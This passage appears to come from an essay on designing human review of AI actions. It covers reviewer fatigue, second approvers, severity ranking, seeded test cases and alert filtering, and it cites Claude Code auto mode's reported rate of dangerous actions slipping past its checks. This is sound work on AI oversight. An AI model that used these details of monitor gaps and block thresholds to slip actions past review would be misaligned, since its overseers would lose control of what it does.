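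A review budget has to specify what happens to the cases it leaves out. If the gate raises its threshold, they go ahead unreviewed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes instead responding to a large number of referrals by narrowing what the AI system may do or bringing in a second approver. Narrowing the system's scope means it generates fewer referrals, but also lowers its coverage.

A second approver helps only if the organisation has one to spare. In the earlier example, two reviewers who each read all 200 cases would together catch 84% of the dangerous ones if they made mistakes independently. If they took 100 cases each, they would catch about 79%. Reviewers tend to miss the same hard cases, which would lower the 84% figure, so splitting the cases may well be better.

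Ranking cases by severity lets reviewers read the worst ones before they get tired. In Turan's model, this would solve the problem completely, because the cases at the end of the pile can't tire a reviewer who has already read the more severe ones. Ranking requires cases that can wait, as welds can, and it doesn't help when the gate confidently ranks a dangerous case last.

Batching also suits cases that can wait. Taylor-Phillips and colleagues recommend uninterrupted reading sessions of whatever length the specialist chooses. For Anthropic's agent, batching could mean approving a plan instead of each command. Users reject 39% of the plans they see but only 3% of the individual requests. This suggests that they read the plans, but it doesn't prove that they would catch more dangerous commands, because they also reject plans for reasons unrelated to danger.

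A firm can also check whether reviewers are still paying attention by adding *seeded cases*, such as radiographs with known cracks, to their work. Airports routinely add images of simulated weapons to baggage scans. With 20 seeded cases, a reviewer who catches 95% will miss about one, and a reviewer who catches 60% will miss about eight, so a serious decline shows up quickly. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests tracking whether people disagree with the AI less over time. Disagreement can fall because reviewers are less attentive or because the AI has improved, and seeded cases can show which has happened. They take up some of the reviewers' time and have to look like real cases.

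Better filtering reduces the number of referrals. In *Alert burden when monitoring patients’ vital signs continuously at home*, filters for the severity and duration of a problem cut the median number of alerts per patient per day from 74 to five. *Evaluation of Diagnostic Recommendations Embedded in Medication Alerts* tested a machine-learning system that raised alerts on 2.28% of 438,596 prescriptions, and doctors accepted 56.55% of its recommendations. Neither result shows how many real dangers went without an alert.

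Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports both kinds of error. A fast check wrongly blocked 8.5% of harmless actions. Adding a slower check of the flagged actions cut this to 0.4%, but raised the share of dangerous actions that got through from 6.6% to 17% in a small set of 52 real examples. When the system blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to do the task, and a person gets involved only after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. Missing 17% is poor compared with a careful expert but very good compared with testers who missed 86%. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

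Letting the AI decide low-stakes cases alone reduces the reviewers' workload the most. Anthropic's agent may read files and edit those inside its project without any check, since programmers can usually undo the edits.

*Escaping the Agreement Trap* (O'Herlihy and Català, 2026), by researchers at Reddit, proposes choosing where to automate content moderation by how clear the rules are rather than by what is at stake. AI would decide cases only in communities where at least 90% of its decisions have support in the written rules and no more than 15% could have gone either way. On past data, this would have automated 78.6% of decisions. Reddit has not used the method in live moderation, and another AI model judged which decisions the rules supported.

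By that model's judgement, 5.66% of all the decisions had no support in the rules, compared with 2.72% of the automated ones, a reduction of about 52% rather than the reported 64.9%. By subtraction, about 16% of the decisions left for people would be unsupported. Moderators would find a mistake in roughly one case in six, instead of one in 18 across all decisions, which gives them more reason to keep looking. But an AI mistake can do serious harm even when the rule is clear, so a gate of this kind also needs a separate test of how much harm a mistake could do.
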